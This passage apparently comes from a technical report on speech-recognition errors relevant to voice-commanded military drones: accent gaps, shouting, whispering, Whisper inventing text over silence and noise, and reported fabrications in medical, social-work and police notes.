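*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) is the best-known measurement of unequal error rates, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers.

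The team compared 206 short phrases for which Black and white speakers had used identical words, and the error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers. The Black speakers' wording was also slightly easier to predict using publicly available language models, so wording was unlikely to be the cause. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the recognisers processed Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm less accurately, probably because too few Black speakers were in the training data. The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents may explain some of the difference.

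Newer recognisers have not reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It narrowed by a statistically significant amount in only two sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest systems. Because the team picked the worst accent in each set, these figures overstate the gap for a typical foreign accent.

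Some later systems made far more errors than earlier ones. In one set, the error rate for speakers whose first language was Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier version of Whisper. The increase was much smaller for American speakers. Developers could easily miss such a change, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in these systems' technical reports covered a range of accents.

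Other 2026 studies had similar results. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested recognisers on 14 English accents and found that even those with low average error rates did much worse on some accents than on others. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), the largest Whisper model had an error rate of about 38% on recordings of 57 speakers, compared with 2–3% on a standard set of English audiobooks. The two sets differ in more than accent, so the comparison exaggerates its effect. The accent is still relevant to armed forces, because the British Army recruits Gurkha soldiers in Nepal. These studies mostly tested openly available models, and the best commercial services of late 2026 may do better.

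Larger models may still have specific weaknesses. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) used 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers to study words that lose a final consonant, such as "test" pronounced "tes'". The missing consonant mainly caused errors in the word itself and had little effect on the overall word error rate. In a military order, transcribing "hold" as "hole" would add only one word error but remove the verb. Larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser made fewer errors overall, but did not consistently reduce those caused by missing consonants.

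### Shouting, fear and exertion

Shouting raises vocal pitch, lengthens vowels and strengthens them more than consonants. For *BERSting at the Screams* (Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025), 98 actors spoke, shouted and screamed nonsense phrases such as "five special guest treasures" while acting out different emotions. They recorded themselves at home on smartphones, sometimes from across the room or through a wall.

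| Recogniser | Not shouted | Shouted | Neutral | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper turbo | 23.3% | 37.4% | 22.3% | 34.1% |
| FastConformer | 31.4% | 52.3% | 34.4% | 45.4% |
| QuartzNet | 50.5% | 83.5% | 58.2% | 71.9% |

All of these error rates are high, partly because nonsense phrases give the decoder no useful context, so the differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves. QuartzNet, which is also part of the Navy's training software, did especially badly on shouting. The fear was acted, and real fear may affect the voice differently. The neutral and fearful recordings also include both shouted and ordinary speech. In a noisy vehicle, shouting makes the voice easier to hear over the engine, but a test in people's homes cannot measure that benefit.

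Exertion changes the timing of speech. *Acoustical Analysis of Speech Under Physical Stress in Relation to Physical Activities* (2021) describes faster breathing and frequent pauses for breath in addition to grammatical pauses. The voice may also become unsteady, and speakers may repeat words or break them off.

*Investigation on the Robustness of Acoustic Foundation Models on Post Exercise Speech* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on people at rest and after exercise. The error rate rose from 12.3% to 14.6% for FunASR, the most robust model, and from 11.5% to 19.9% for HuBERT-Large. Whisper Large v3's rate changed little, from 21.3% to 22.6%. The two sets had different speakers (11 at rest and 64 after exercise), and some of the recordings after exercise were free speech instead of reading, so exertion may not account for the whole increase.

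On speech recorded after exercise, Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of 49% for non-fluent English speakers and 22% for fluent ones. Only 34 recordings came from non-fluent speakers, but all nine recognisers did worse on them.

### Whispering and masks

The vocal cords do not vibrate in a whisper, so the voice has no pitch, "b" sounds much like "p", and the speech is a quiet hiss that resembles background noise. Equipment designed for noisy places can therefore remove it. Rekimoto, Nishimura and Yang (2026), in *NasoVoce*, found that the voice isolation feature of Apple's AirPods Pro 2 worked well for normal speech on a train but suppressed whispers almost completely. They also note that conventional throat microphones rely mainly on vocal cord vibration, so a tank crew's throat microphone may be useless for whispered orders. Their alternative, a microphone combined with a vibration sensor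 on the bridge of the nose, improved recognition of whispers in moderate noise, though accuracy still fell considerably as the noise grew.

In a quiet room, the best recognisers can now handle whispers. *Beyond Word Error Rate* tested recognisers on studio recordings of 107 people who read the same passage normally and in a whisper. Whispering added less than one percentage point to the error rate for services from Google, ElevenLabs, Meta and OpenAI, but 24 points for Zoom's service and 10 for a copy of Whisper that the researchers ran themselves. The passage is well known, which may have made it easier to recognise. The best results also came from services that run on their providers' servers, and a soldier whispering near an enemy may not be able to connect to them.

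Masks muffle the high-pitched parts of consonants, restrict the jaw and trap breath noise near the microphone. There are few relevant measurements, but in the 2004 cockpit tests, oxygen masks led to many more inserted words. A recogniser tested with a headset may not work with a gas mask.

### What an average hides in a coalition force

In a coalition, operators with many different accents use the same speech recognition system, and the average error rate can be low even if the system fails for some of them. If eighteen of twenty operators have a word error rate of 3% and the other two have 38%, the average is 6.5%. Assuming word errors are independent, about half of all ten-word orders would be free of errors at that average rate. The actual share would be 74% for the eighteen operators and under 1% for the other two.

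Real measurements also show that an average can hide high error rates for some speakers. Koenecke and colleagues treated a transcript as unusable if more than half its words were wrong, which was the case for 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'. That gap is much wider than the averages suggest. In the whispering test, one AssemblyAI model averaged an error rate of 8.1%, but the rate was 20% or more for 17 of the 107 speakers.

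Operators may try to reduce errors by changing how they speak. Mojarad and Tang cite research that found African Americans doing this so that software would recognise them. A soldier could learn to do it in training, but would probably find it hard to keep up under fire. Armies should therefore measure each operator's error rate in the conditions in which that person will give orders.

### Accent training and adaptation to each speaker

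The Singapore result shows that an army can adapt a recogniser with tens of hours of its own recordings. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of British accents in spoken banking queries, supports this approach. It traced the accent gap to training data rather than the recogniser's design, and fine-tuning closed much of the gap for a small model. An army would probably find it harder to transcribe the speech accurately than to record it, and security rules may prevent allies from sharing the recordings.

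Fine-tuning can also raise the error rate. Xue and colleagues halved one model's error rate on speech after exercise, from 45% to 23%, but the same procedure raised the rate for Whisper's base model from 27% to 58%. This may be partly because they had only about four hours of recordings. Wee and colleagues cite an Airbus project in which errors on accents from earlier training rose after training on Chinese-accented speech.

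A coalition could avoid this by keeping one shared recogniser and adding a small module for each accent. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of accented conversation, reports that earlier research found such modules worked better than retraining the whole model. The system could load the right module when an operator logs in, although some operators' speech will not fit any available accent.

Adapting the recogniser to each speaker would avoid the need for accent categories, but there is less evidence for this approach. Al-Ali and colleagues had ten people record both the training and test answers so that researchers could test personalised recognisers, but they have not reported any results. Each person recorded roughly an hour and a half of training speech. A permanent vehicle crew would have time to record that much, but an allied soldier who joined the crew that morning would not. Recordings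 from a quiet office would also lack the shouting and breathlessness of combat, so some of the training speech would have to come from field exercises.

Comparing several speech recognisers on an army's own operators takes much less data than training one, and the whispering results show how much the choice of recogniser can matter. The army would have to repeat the test after every software update, because some newer systems were much worse than older ones for particular accents.

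## Why recognisers write text when nobody is speaking

Noise, damaged audio and unfamiliar accents mostly cause a recogniser to get words wrong or leave them out. When the audio contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, but some recognisers write a fluent sentence anyway. Researchers call such an invented transcript a hallucination. Most of the evidence concerns Whisper, still the most widely used open recogniser. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) puts downloads of Whisper's large-v3 version at about 4.6 million a month, eight times as many as its nearest open rival.

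### How expectation replaces evidence

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, calls the model's decoder an "audio-conditional language model". Static fits every word about equally badly, so in the earlier formula for the odds between two words, F × L, the evidence from the sound (F) is close to 1. The odds then depend almost entirely on the expectation from context (L). At the start of a transcript there are no earlier words either, so the decoder tends to produce whatever opened many transcripts in its training data.

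To write nothing, the decoder has to pick the end token first. Whether it does so depends on the margin between two scores:

m = score of the end token − score of the best word

The decoder stops only if m, the log-probability of stopping minus that of the most probable word, is above zero. Otherwise that word is e⁻ᵐ times as probable as stopping. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues measured this margin in *The Null Token Knows* (2026), using texts that Whisper had invented from non-speech audio. For large-v3 it averaged −4.9 at the first position, which makes a word about 130 times as probable as stopping. Whisper's standard settings also block the end token as the first output, but lifting the block did not change how often the models invented text, because a word was still more probable than stopping.

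The network contains the information it would need to stop. Borodin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the decoder's internal values, and it separated 630 non-speech clips from 430 speech clips almost perfectly. The end token also scored higher on non-speech than on speech, but at least one word still scored higher than the end token. Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from the choice of recordings, since all the speech came from one collection and the other sounds came from elsewhere.

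*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that the decoder supplies the text. Each layer of the large-v3 decoder has 20 self-attention heads, components that relate the next token to those already written. Switching off three of them in every layer cut the share of street-noise clips with any output from 99.97% to 24.10%. It also raised the word error rate on audiobooks from 2.1% to 3.6%, so these heads also help with real speech.

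Whisper guards against this fault with a special token that marks a segment as containing no speech. In the procedure that Radford and colleagues describe, the software discards a segment if the probability of this token exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written text is below −1. An average of −1 corresponds to a probability of about 37% per token. If the decoder writes a stock phrase with more confidence than that, the software keeps it, even if the no-speech probability is 99%. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that invented text often has high confidence and a low no-speech probability, and so passes both tests. The check is also not independent of the fault. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper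 via Hallucination Space Projection* that the same decoder writes the text and estimates whether anyone is speaking.

### What Whisper learned from web video

OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio with matching transcripts. It cut the recordings into 30-second segments and paired each with the text for that interval. The team filtered out many poor transcripts, including some that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio, but the collection was too large to check by hand. Aparin and colleagues argue that some silence, noise and music therefore came with arbitrary text, and that Whisper learned to associate the two. The closing music of a video is a likely example, because the captions over it may thank viewers or credit the subtitler.

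In a related error, early versions of Whisper guessed the speaker's name, almost always wrongly, because many of the training transcripts included one. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without names. A recogniser can evidently reproduce caption conventions when nothing in the audio supports them.

OpenAI included only a sample of the segments without speech in Whisper's training data. Borodin and colleagues tested whether the share of non-speech matters by retraining the small part of Whisper that scores the end token, on mixtures with 10% to 90% non-speech. The larger the share, the more strongly the retrained models favoured stopping. A shortage of examples without speech is therefore a plausible cause of the fault, although this experiment cannot show why OpenAI's own models have it.

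### Padding, earlier text and repetition loops

Whisper always processes a 30-second window, and its software fills the unused part with digital silence when a recording is shorter. For a three-second radio transmission, 90% of the window is padding. The padding seems to do little harm when the recording contains a clear phrase. Zolkepli added two seconds of room noise before and after synthetic spoken phrases, and the share that large-v3 recovered fell only from 69.8% to 68.5%.

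Longer stretches without speech are generally riskier. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) cut or extended 200 non-speech recordings to fixed lengths. Large-v3 wrote text on 52% of the clips at one second, 12% at ten seconds, 27% at twenty seconds and 62% at thirty seconds. It is unclear why the rate was lower at ten seconds than at one. The same sound usually produced different text at different lengths, so a noise does not reliably trigger a particular phrase.

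The team also added non-speech sounds before, after or on both sides of 80 spoken recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. A loop or a known stock phrase appeared in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added sound, 12% with ten seconds and 45% with thirty. The share rose noticeably once the whole recording exceeded 30 seconds, when Whisper has to start a second window. Pure silence had a similar effect to noise. The true rates may be higher, because the team did not count invented phrases missing from its list.

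When a recording fills several windows, the software can give the decoder the previous window's text as context. OpenAI trained Whisper to use this context to resolve unclear words. Providing it lowered the average word error rate across seven sets of long recordings from 10.2% to 10.0%, but raised the rate on one set from 4.6% to 6.2%. Radford and colleagues warn that a bad transcript of one window can spoil the next. An invented sentence may therefore make further inventions more likely.

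Repetition loops develop in a similar way within a window. Once the decoder has written a phrase twice, a third copy becomes more likely, and each further copy makes the next more likely still. Borodin and colleagues found that after about thirty tokens of invented text, Whisper large-v3 was still about 3,000 times as likely to add another word as to stop. For the five other versions of Whisper, the ratio was roughly 12 to 130. OpenAI's software checks for loops by compressing the text, because repetitive text shrinks much more than ordinary prose. If the text shrinks too much, the software tries again, choosing tokens with some randomness.

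Real speech can also set off a loop. Zolkepli tested 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase occurs a known number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, the faster turbo version of Whisper wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the recording contained. Large-v3 wrote no extra repeats at the same point in the ranking. Soldiers often repeat urgent words on the radio, such as "cease fire, cease fire". Extra copies of that order would do no harm, but extra copies of "up ten" could send a drone far too high if the software treats each one as a new order.

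### How often Whisper writes over silence, music and noise

Zolkepli's benchmark, published in September 2026, contains three sets of clips whose correct transcript is empty. The 42 silent clips combine six levels of room noise with seven durations. The 600 music clips come from the Free Music Archive. The third set has 1,168 clips of sounds whose labels rule out a human voice. The software always took the most probable token, let Whisper identify the language and did not retry suspicious output. The table shows how often three unmodified versions of Whisper wrote words for these clips.

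| Clips | Large-v2 | Large-v3 | Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (42) | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music (600) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other non-speech sound (1,168) | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

All three versions wrote at least one character, if only a full stop, for every clip. The figures for silence are the least precise, because a single clip changes them by 2.4 percentage points. Some of the music may include singing, so a few of the words transcribed from it could be real. The third row is the most reliable. Whisper's design does not make the fault inevitable, as Zolkepli reduced the silence figure for large-v3 to 2.4% with further training, though this made the model somewhat less accurate.

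Zolkepli also ran large-v3 on several existing collections and counted only obvious failures, in which the model repeated a token at least six times in a row or wrote words where a separate voice activity detector found no speech.

| Collection | Type of recording | Clips with an obvious failure |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings recorded from a distance | 2.94% |
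| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | Company conference calls | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | Clean audio with unreliable transcripts | 0.11% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 0.05% |
| People's Speech, "clean" part | Curated read speech | 0.01% |

AudioSet and GigaSpeech both draw on YouTube. Their rates differ so much because GigaSpeech keeps only the stretches with speech, which removes most of the audio that triggers the fault. Most test sets for speech recognition are cut in the same way. Word error rate is also undefined when nobody speaks, so it cannot measure the fault. In the tests by Borodin and colleagues, large-v3 had a word error rate of 2.0% on audiobooks but wrote words for 77% of non-speech clips.

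These yields understate how often the fault occurs in the speech collections, because an invented phrase next to real speech usually did not count. Many AudioSet clips contain people talking, so the AudioSet figure is not a rate for non-speech audio.

### Why published rates differ so much

The best-known figure for large-v3 is much lower than Zolkepli's. Barański and colleagues ran it on 301,317 non-speech recordings in 2025 and found text on 40.3% of them. Other published rates for the same model range from 21% to almost 100%:

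| Study | Sound | What counted as an invention | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Street noise (UrbanSound8K) | Any output | 99.97% |
| Borodin and colleagues | 150 clips of the same street noise | Output with letters | 97% |
| Zolkepli | Voice-free clips from FSD50K | Output with words | 89.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Street noise, background noise and sound effects | Clips that Whisper's filter would let through | 86.9% |
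| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Street noise (UrbanSound8K) | Any output left after the filter | 76.1% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | Any output left after the filter | 44.3% |
| Barański and colleagues | Mixed sounds without music | Output with letters or digits | 40.3% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Voice-free clips from FSD50K | Any output left after the filter | 21.4% |

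The street-noise rows are the easiest to compare. Counting only output that contains letters changes those figures little, whereas Whisper's no-speech filter removes about a quarter of the invented transcripts. On silence, the choice of what to count matters much more, because the output is often a single full stop. Zolkepli's figure for large-v3 on silence is 61.9% if only words count and 100% if any character counts.

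The type of sound matters too. With the same filter and the same definition, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala measured 76% on street noise and 44% on environmental sounds. They also report 21% on FSD50K, but that figure matches the one they give for the small version of Whisper to two decimal places, so one of the two may be a copying error.

Barański and colleagues probably lowered their rate of invented text by excluding music and leaving most of Whisper's settings at their defaults. They also told Whisper that the language was English. The figure that applies to a developer's system depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, offers none of Whisper's usual filter settings, so moving a working recogniser to it could raise the rate without any change to the model.

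### What the invented text says

Most invented transcripts come from a short list of phrases. In the 2025 tests by Barański and colleagues, "thank you" made up 25% of them and "thanks for watching" another 10%. The ten most common outputs, which included "so", "you", "oh" and "okay", accounted for over half. Rarer ones included subtitle credits, "meow" and obscene threats. Wang and colleagues got a different mix from the same model, which transcribed 55% of the street-noise clips as "so". Only 8.5% of those invented transcripts were longer than five tokens. Whisper produces other stock phrases in other languages, such as the Russian for "to be continued".

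None of the common phrases is an order to a vehicle, but this is only partly reassuring because many invented texts are rare. About 40,000 of the 121,378 invented texts in the 2025 tests occurred only once, so one non-speech recording in eight produced a text that would not be on any list of known phrases. The researchers did not count how many of these resembled instructions.

Short inventions can also matter. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark the invented words in transcripts of company conference calls produced by seven recognisers, including four versions of Whisper. The team chose difficult recordings, so the results don't measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. All the recordings contained speech, so inventions also appear next to real words. "Okay", "yeah" and "ahead" were among the inventions of all seven recognisers, and "yes" was among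 those of six. A machine that has just asked its operator to confirm an order could take any of these words as approval.

"Ahead" and "question" would be normal on a conference call, where a moderator says "go ahead" or announces the next question. Neither is among the most common inventions from pure noise, so the setting may influence what a recogniser invents. An armed force that trains a recogniser on its own radio traffic, as the Singapore Air Force did, would also change which words the decoder is likely to output. It might then invent call signs, headings and heights instead of thanks to viewers. The studies above did not test this, but it follows from the mechanism, and such inventions would be more dangerous and harder to spot.

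### Other designs, and models that learn from Whisper

Some recognisers are much less prone to this fault. CTC and RNN-T models, two common alternatives to Whisper's design, work through the sound slice by slice and can output a "blank" whenever a slice adds nothing to the text. Borodin and colleagues ran 15 unmodified recognisers on the same 630 non-speech clips. A CTC model called Conformer-CTC wrote something on 11.1% of them, and its RNN-T counterpart on 1.9%. Both usually wrote a short fragment. However, the design does not always prevent the fault, since another CTC model, HuBERT-large, wrote letters on 61.4% of the clips.

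A bigger model is not necessarily safer either. Whisper large-v3 makes fewer errors on speech than Whisper medium, but it wrote words on a quarter of the silent clips, while medium wrote nothing on any of them.

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, looked for fluent inventions in the output of one CTC and one RNN-T model on about 10,000 recordings of degraded or accented speech. They confirmed one from the CTC model and eight from the RNN-T model, and estimated that they had missed a few dozen more from the RNN-T model. In one case, one of the models transcribed a remark about birds that look like dinosaurs as "other things about her that look like a diamond sword". When the team disabled the last stage of each encoder, so that the sound no longer properly guided the text, the models produced gibberish or endless repetition, but never a fluent invention.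 Losing that guidance is therefore not enough to produce a believable sentence. The recogniser probably also needs a decoder that can generate fluent text without it.

Whisper's tendency to write text when nobody is speaking may spread to other models through training data. Human transcription is expensive, so developers often run Whisper on unlabelled recordings and train a new model on the transcripts. Distil-Whisper was trained this way. Nvidia trained its Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 recognisers using Granary, a collection in 25 languages that was also transcribed this way. The developers filter out invented transcripts before training. Zolkepli argues that this hides the problem without fixing it, because the new model is never trained on a noisy clip paired with an empty transcript and so cannot learn when to write nothing.

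The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test any of these models. Nvidia added non-speech audio to the training data of Canary-1B-v2 to counter the problem. According to Wang and colleagues, Distil-Whisper's developers found it less prone than the original Whisper to inventing text on long recordings. Copying is also not the only cause, since the first Canary-1B came out before Granary and still wrote words on 77.5% of the non-speech clips in tests by Borodin and colleagues. An army that replaces Whisper with a newer model, whatever that model's origin, should therefore test it on non-speech audio.

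### What to expect on a push-to-talk channel

None of these studies used military radio traffic, and Zolkepli's benchmark has no narrowband audio at all. What follows is inference from civilian recordings.

Push-to-talk should reduce the problem, because the recogniser receives sound only while someone holds down the key. The risk remains when nobody speaks for some or all of a transmission. An accidental key press, for example, produces a short clip of engine noise. In the 2025 tests, Whisper wrote text on about half of the clips that were one second long. At that rate, if a unit makes 200 transmissions a day and 5% of them are accidental, the recogniser would invent about five messages a day.

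The problem is worse when the key stays open. Borodin and colleagues measured 62 invented words per minute when the turbo version transcribed long recordings with gaps between the speech. A stuck key on a noisy vehicle could add several hundred invented words to the transcript in ten minutes, and any real order would be mixed in with them. An operator who holds down the key while thinking leaves a similar gap in the order, although a pause of a second or two seems to carry little risk.

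A recogniser at the far end of the radio link receives static as well as engine noise. Because many codecs rebuild every sound as an artificial voice, the engine might also sound more like speech when it arrives than it did at the microphone. This could make invented transcripts more frequent, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

An army could measure, with little work, how often its recogniser writes text when nobody is speaking. It would need recordings without speech from its own radios and vehicles. Nobody would have to transcribe them, because the correct transcript is always empty.

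## Reported cases of invented or misattributed speech

Outside the laboratory, recognisers have written down words nobody said in interviews, medical consultations and public meetings. In many reported cases a language model then turned the transcript into a note or report, so the recogniser was not necessarily at fault. Suppose a drone's task contains a command that its operator never gave. The command could have entered in any of these ways:

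- **The recogniser invented it.** The operator paused with the key held down, and the transcript gained the words "return to base".
- **The recogniser correctly transcribed somebody else.** The words came from another crew's radio, and the software treated them as the operator's.
- **The language model added it.** The transcript was accurate, but the task contains a height that nobody mentioned.

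A better recogniser would fix only the first of these. Misheard words are a separate problem.

### The first systematic count

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran the first large outside test for invented text in transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper. They used interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The team cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each and sent every clip to the Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

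Invented text often changes between runs, while correctly transcribed words stay the same. The team therefore hand-checked clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the human transcript. They confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. In one, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts added fluent instructions on the same subject, the April one about softened butter and a mixing bowl, and the May one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

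The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that came out the same both times. Stock phrases such as "thank you", which dominated the later tests on pure noise, are the most likely to repeat.

Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in 312 transcripts of 187 clips and classed 38% of those transcripts as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%; made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%; and false authority in 8%. The last category includes thanking viewers for watching, so "harmful" covers some fairly mild text. The categories also don't show how many inventions a machine could have taken for a command, though someone could count them in the published transcripts.

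Inventions occurred in 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Pauses are a likely reason, since an average of 41% of each aphasia clip contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. The effect of pauses was modest, however. In the team's statistical model, going from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of an invention by

e^(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.28

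Ten extra spoken words multiply the odds by about 1.75. On these figures, a long order carries more risk than a short one with a few hesitations. However, the model is for clips averaging ten seconds, and a recording made while a key sticks for several minutes is far longer.

### What the follow-up tests can show

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues sent the 187 clips to Whisper again, and only 12 still produced invented text. Random variation between runs cannot explain most of this drop. The earlier counts imply that 125 clips had failed in both runs and 62 in only one, so a clip that failed in one run had about an 80% chance of failing in the other. The team credits the improvement to changes that OpenAI probably made in late November. But in a random sample of 250 clips, Whisper invented text for one clip whose spring transcript had contained none.

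The team also tried services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI on the 187 clips and found no comparable inventions. They concluded that the problem was, at the time, specific to OpenAI. But these clips were in the test because Whisper had failed on them. A rival that invented text just as often, but on different clips, would still have had a reasonable chance of inventing nothing here:

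(1 − 0.014)¹⁸⁷ ≈ 7%

Five such results are harder to attribute to chance, so these services probably invented less than Whisper. The result also shows that the recordings did not make invention unavoidable. It cannot show that the other services never invent text, and all seven recognisers in the later study of conference calls did so.

### Why some counts are so much higher

Burke and Schellmann (2024) gathered much higher figures for their Associated Press article, *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*. A University of Michigan researcher found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings that he inspected, and a developer reported it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.

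These people counted whole transcripts, and a longer recording gives the recogniser more chances to invent something. A twenty-minute meeting contains 120 ten-second clips. If each clip has an independent 1.4% chance of containing an invention, the full transcript has about an 82% chance of containing at least one. The reported counts may therefore reflect a similar rate per clip.

The Associated Press investigation was concerned mainly with medicine. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. Burke and Schellmann do not describe an invented sentence in any patient's record. Nabla said it knew of the problem and was working to reduce it, and that clinicians had to edit and approve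 each note. But its tool erased the original audio, so nobody could later compare a note with what the patient had said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that errors can't be caught without this "ground truth".

### Ontario's test of medical note-takers

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a more controlled test of such tools. While choosing suppliers, Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the finished notes with the recordings.

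The agency approved 20 tools, and every one of them had made at least one kind of error:

| Error in the notes | Tools |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information | 9 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Key mental health details missing in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Key mental health details missing in both tests | 6 of 20 |

The fabrications included blood tests, a referral for therapy and the statement "no masses found". The evaluators saw only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the recogniser or the language model had caused an error. "No masses found" is a stock phrase from examination notes, which suggests that the language model supplied it. The recogniser could have misheard the name of the wrong drug, or the language model could have substituted it. Drone tasks and medical notes both have parts that somebody normally fills in, such as a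 height or an examination result. A language model trained on completed examples may supply a value that nobody gave.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often these errors occur in practice. The suppliers also ran the software themselves and sent in the results, so they could have made several attempts and submitted the best. Accuracy was worth only 4% of the total score and had no minimum, so a tool could have scored zero for it and still won approval.

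The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that medical practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The province's guidelines told doctors to check the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended adding that requirement.

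### Social workers' case notes

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of similar tools in social work in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 people, most of them social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. According to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, one social worker said a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had not mentioned it.

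Accounts differ on whether that error reached an official record. The British charity CARE suggests that some false warnings of this kind did. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, gave a more direct account in a webinar that CELCIS published as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. He said the social worker had found the passage and removed it before the note went into the authority's system. The language model is a more likely source of the error than the recogniser, because "suicidal ideation" is a professional's summary of what a person has said.

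Other examples are harder to classify. One child's file contained talk about somebody's cat, which was probably real conversation that did not belong in it. CARE quotes another example, in which a tool might write about "fishfingers or flies or trees" when a child was describing the parents' fights. Those words could be misheard, invented or part of what the child really said. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on care law, similarly distinguishes between invented content, misheard words and irrelevant talk in commenting on the study.

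Interviews can show that these errors happen, but not how often. Bruff said the frequency was hard to establish because local authorities mostly measured how much time the tools saved. None of the social workers reported leaving such errors in their own notes, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' work. Some social workers spent about two minutes checking a note, while others checked it line by line and saved no time.

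### The officer who became a frog

A widely repeated story from Utah shows how real speech can become a false record. According to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, report-writing software generated a report in December 2025 stating that a Heber City police officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel told the station that an officer's body camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background.

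News reports disagree about which product wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Heber City was testing Code Four, from a start-up, and Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon. FOX 13 News mentions Code Four right after the frog story, which implies that it was responsible, while Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* blames Draft One. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* repeats the story without naming a product.

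An earlier version casts doubt on the rest of the story too. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that the city's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council about a frog report in late October. He had heard of it from his son-in-law, who worked for the police in West Jordan, another Utah city. In this version the film was "like, 'Harry Potter'", and the report also mentioned a magic book that granted wishes. Heber City's trial seems to have started only in early November. If the chief's version is right, the report came from another department and perhaps from another product.

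The original draft might have settled the matter, but Draft One does not keep its drafts, according to The Park Record. The digital rights group EFF found that it is often impossible to tell whether Draft One or the officer wrote a given part of a police report.

In both police accounts, the recogniser transcribed real speech from a television, and the language model treated it as part of the incident. This could have happened even if the transcript had a word error rate of zero. A voice activity detector would not have helped, because a film contains speech.

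Something similar could happen in an armoured vehicle if a loudspeaker is playing another unit's radio traffic while the operator holds down the key to speak. The operator's microphone might pick up "advance to the bridge", an order meant for another unit's drone. This error would be harder to notice than the frog because the order looks normal in a transcript.

Heber City police kept using AI to write reports. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), Sever says that a report that used to take an hour now takes about ten minutes, and that officers still review each one. The nearby Summit County Sheriff's Office tried Draft One with a setting that puts obvious errors into every draft to make deputies read it carefully. The Park Record reports that this reduced the time savings, and the office dropped the software. An operator directing drones in combat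 would have far less time to check a transcript than a deputy at the station.

### Where each error arose

The table sorts the reported cases by their most likely origin.

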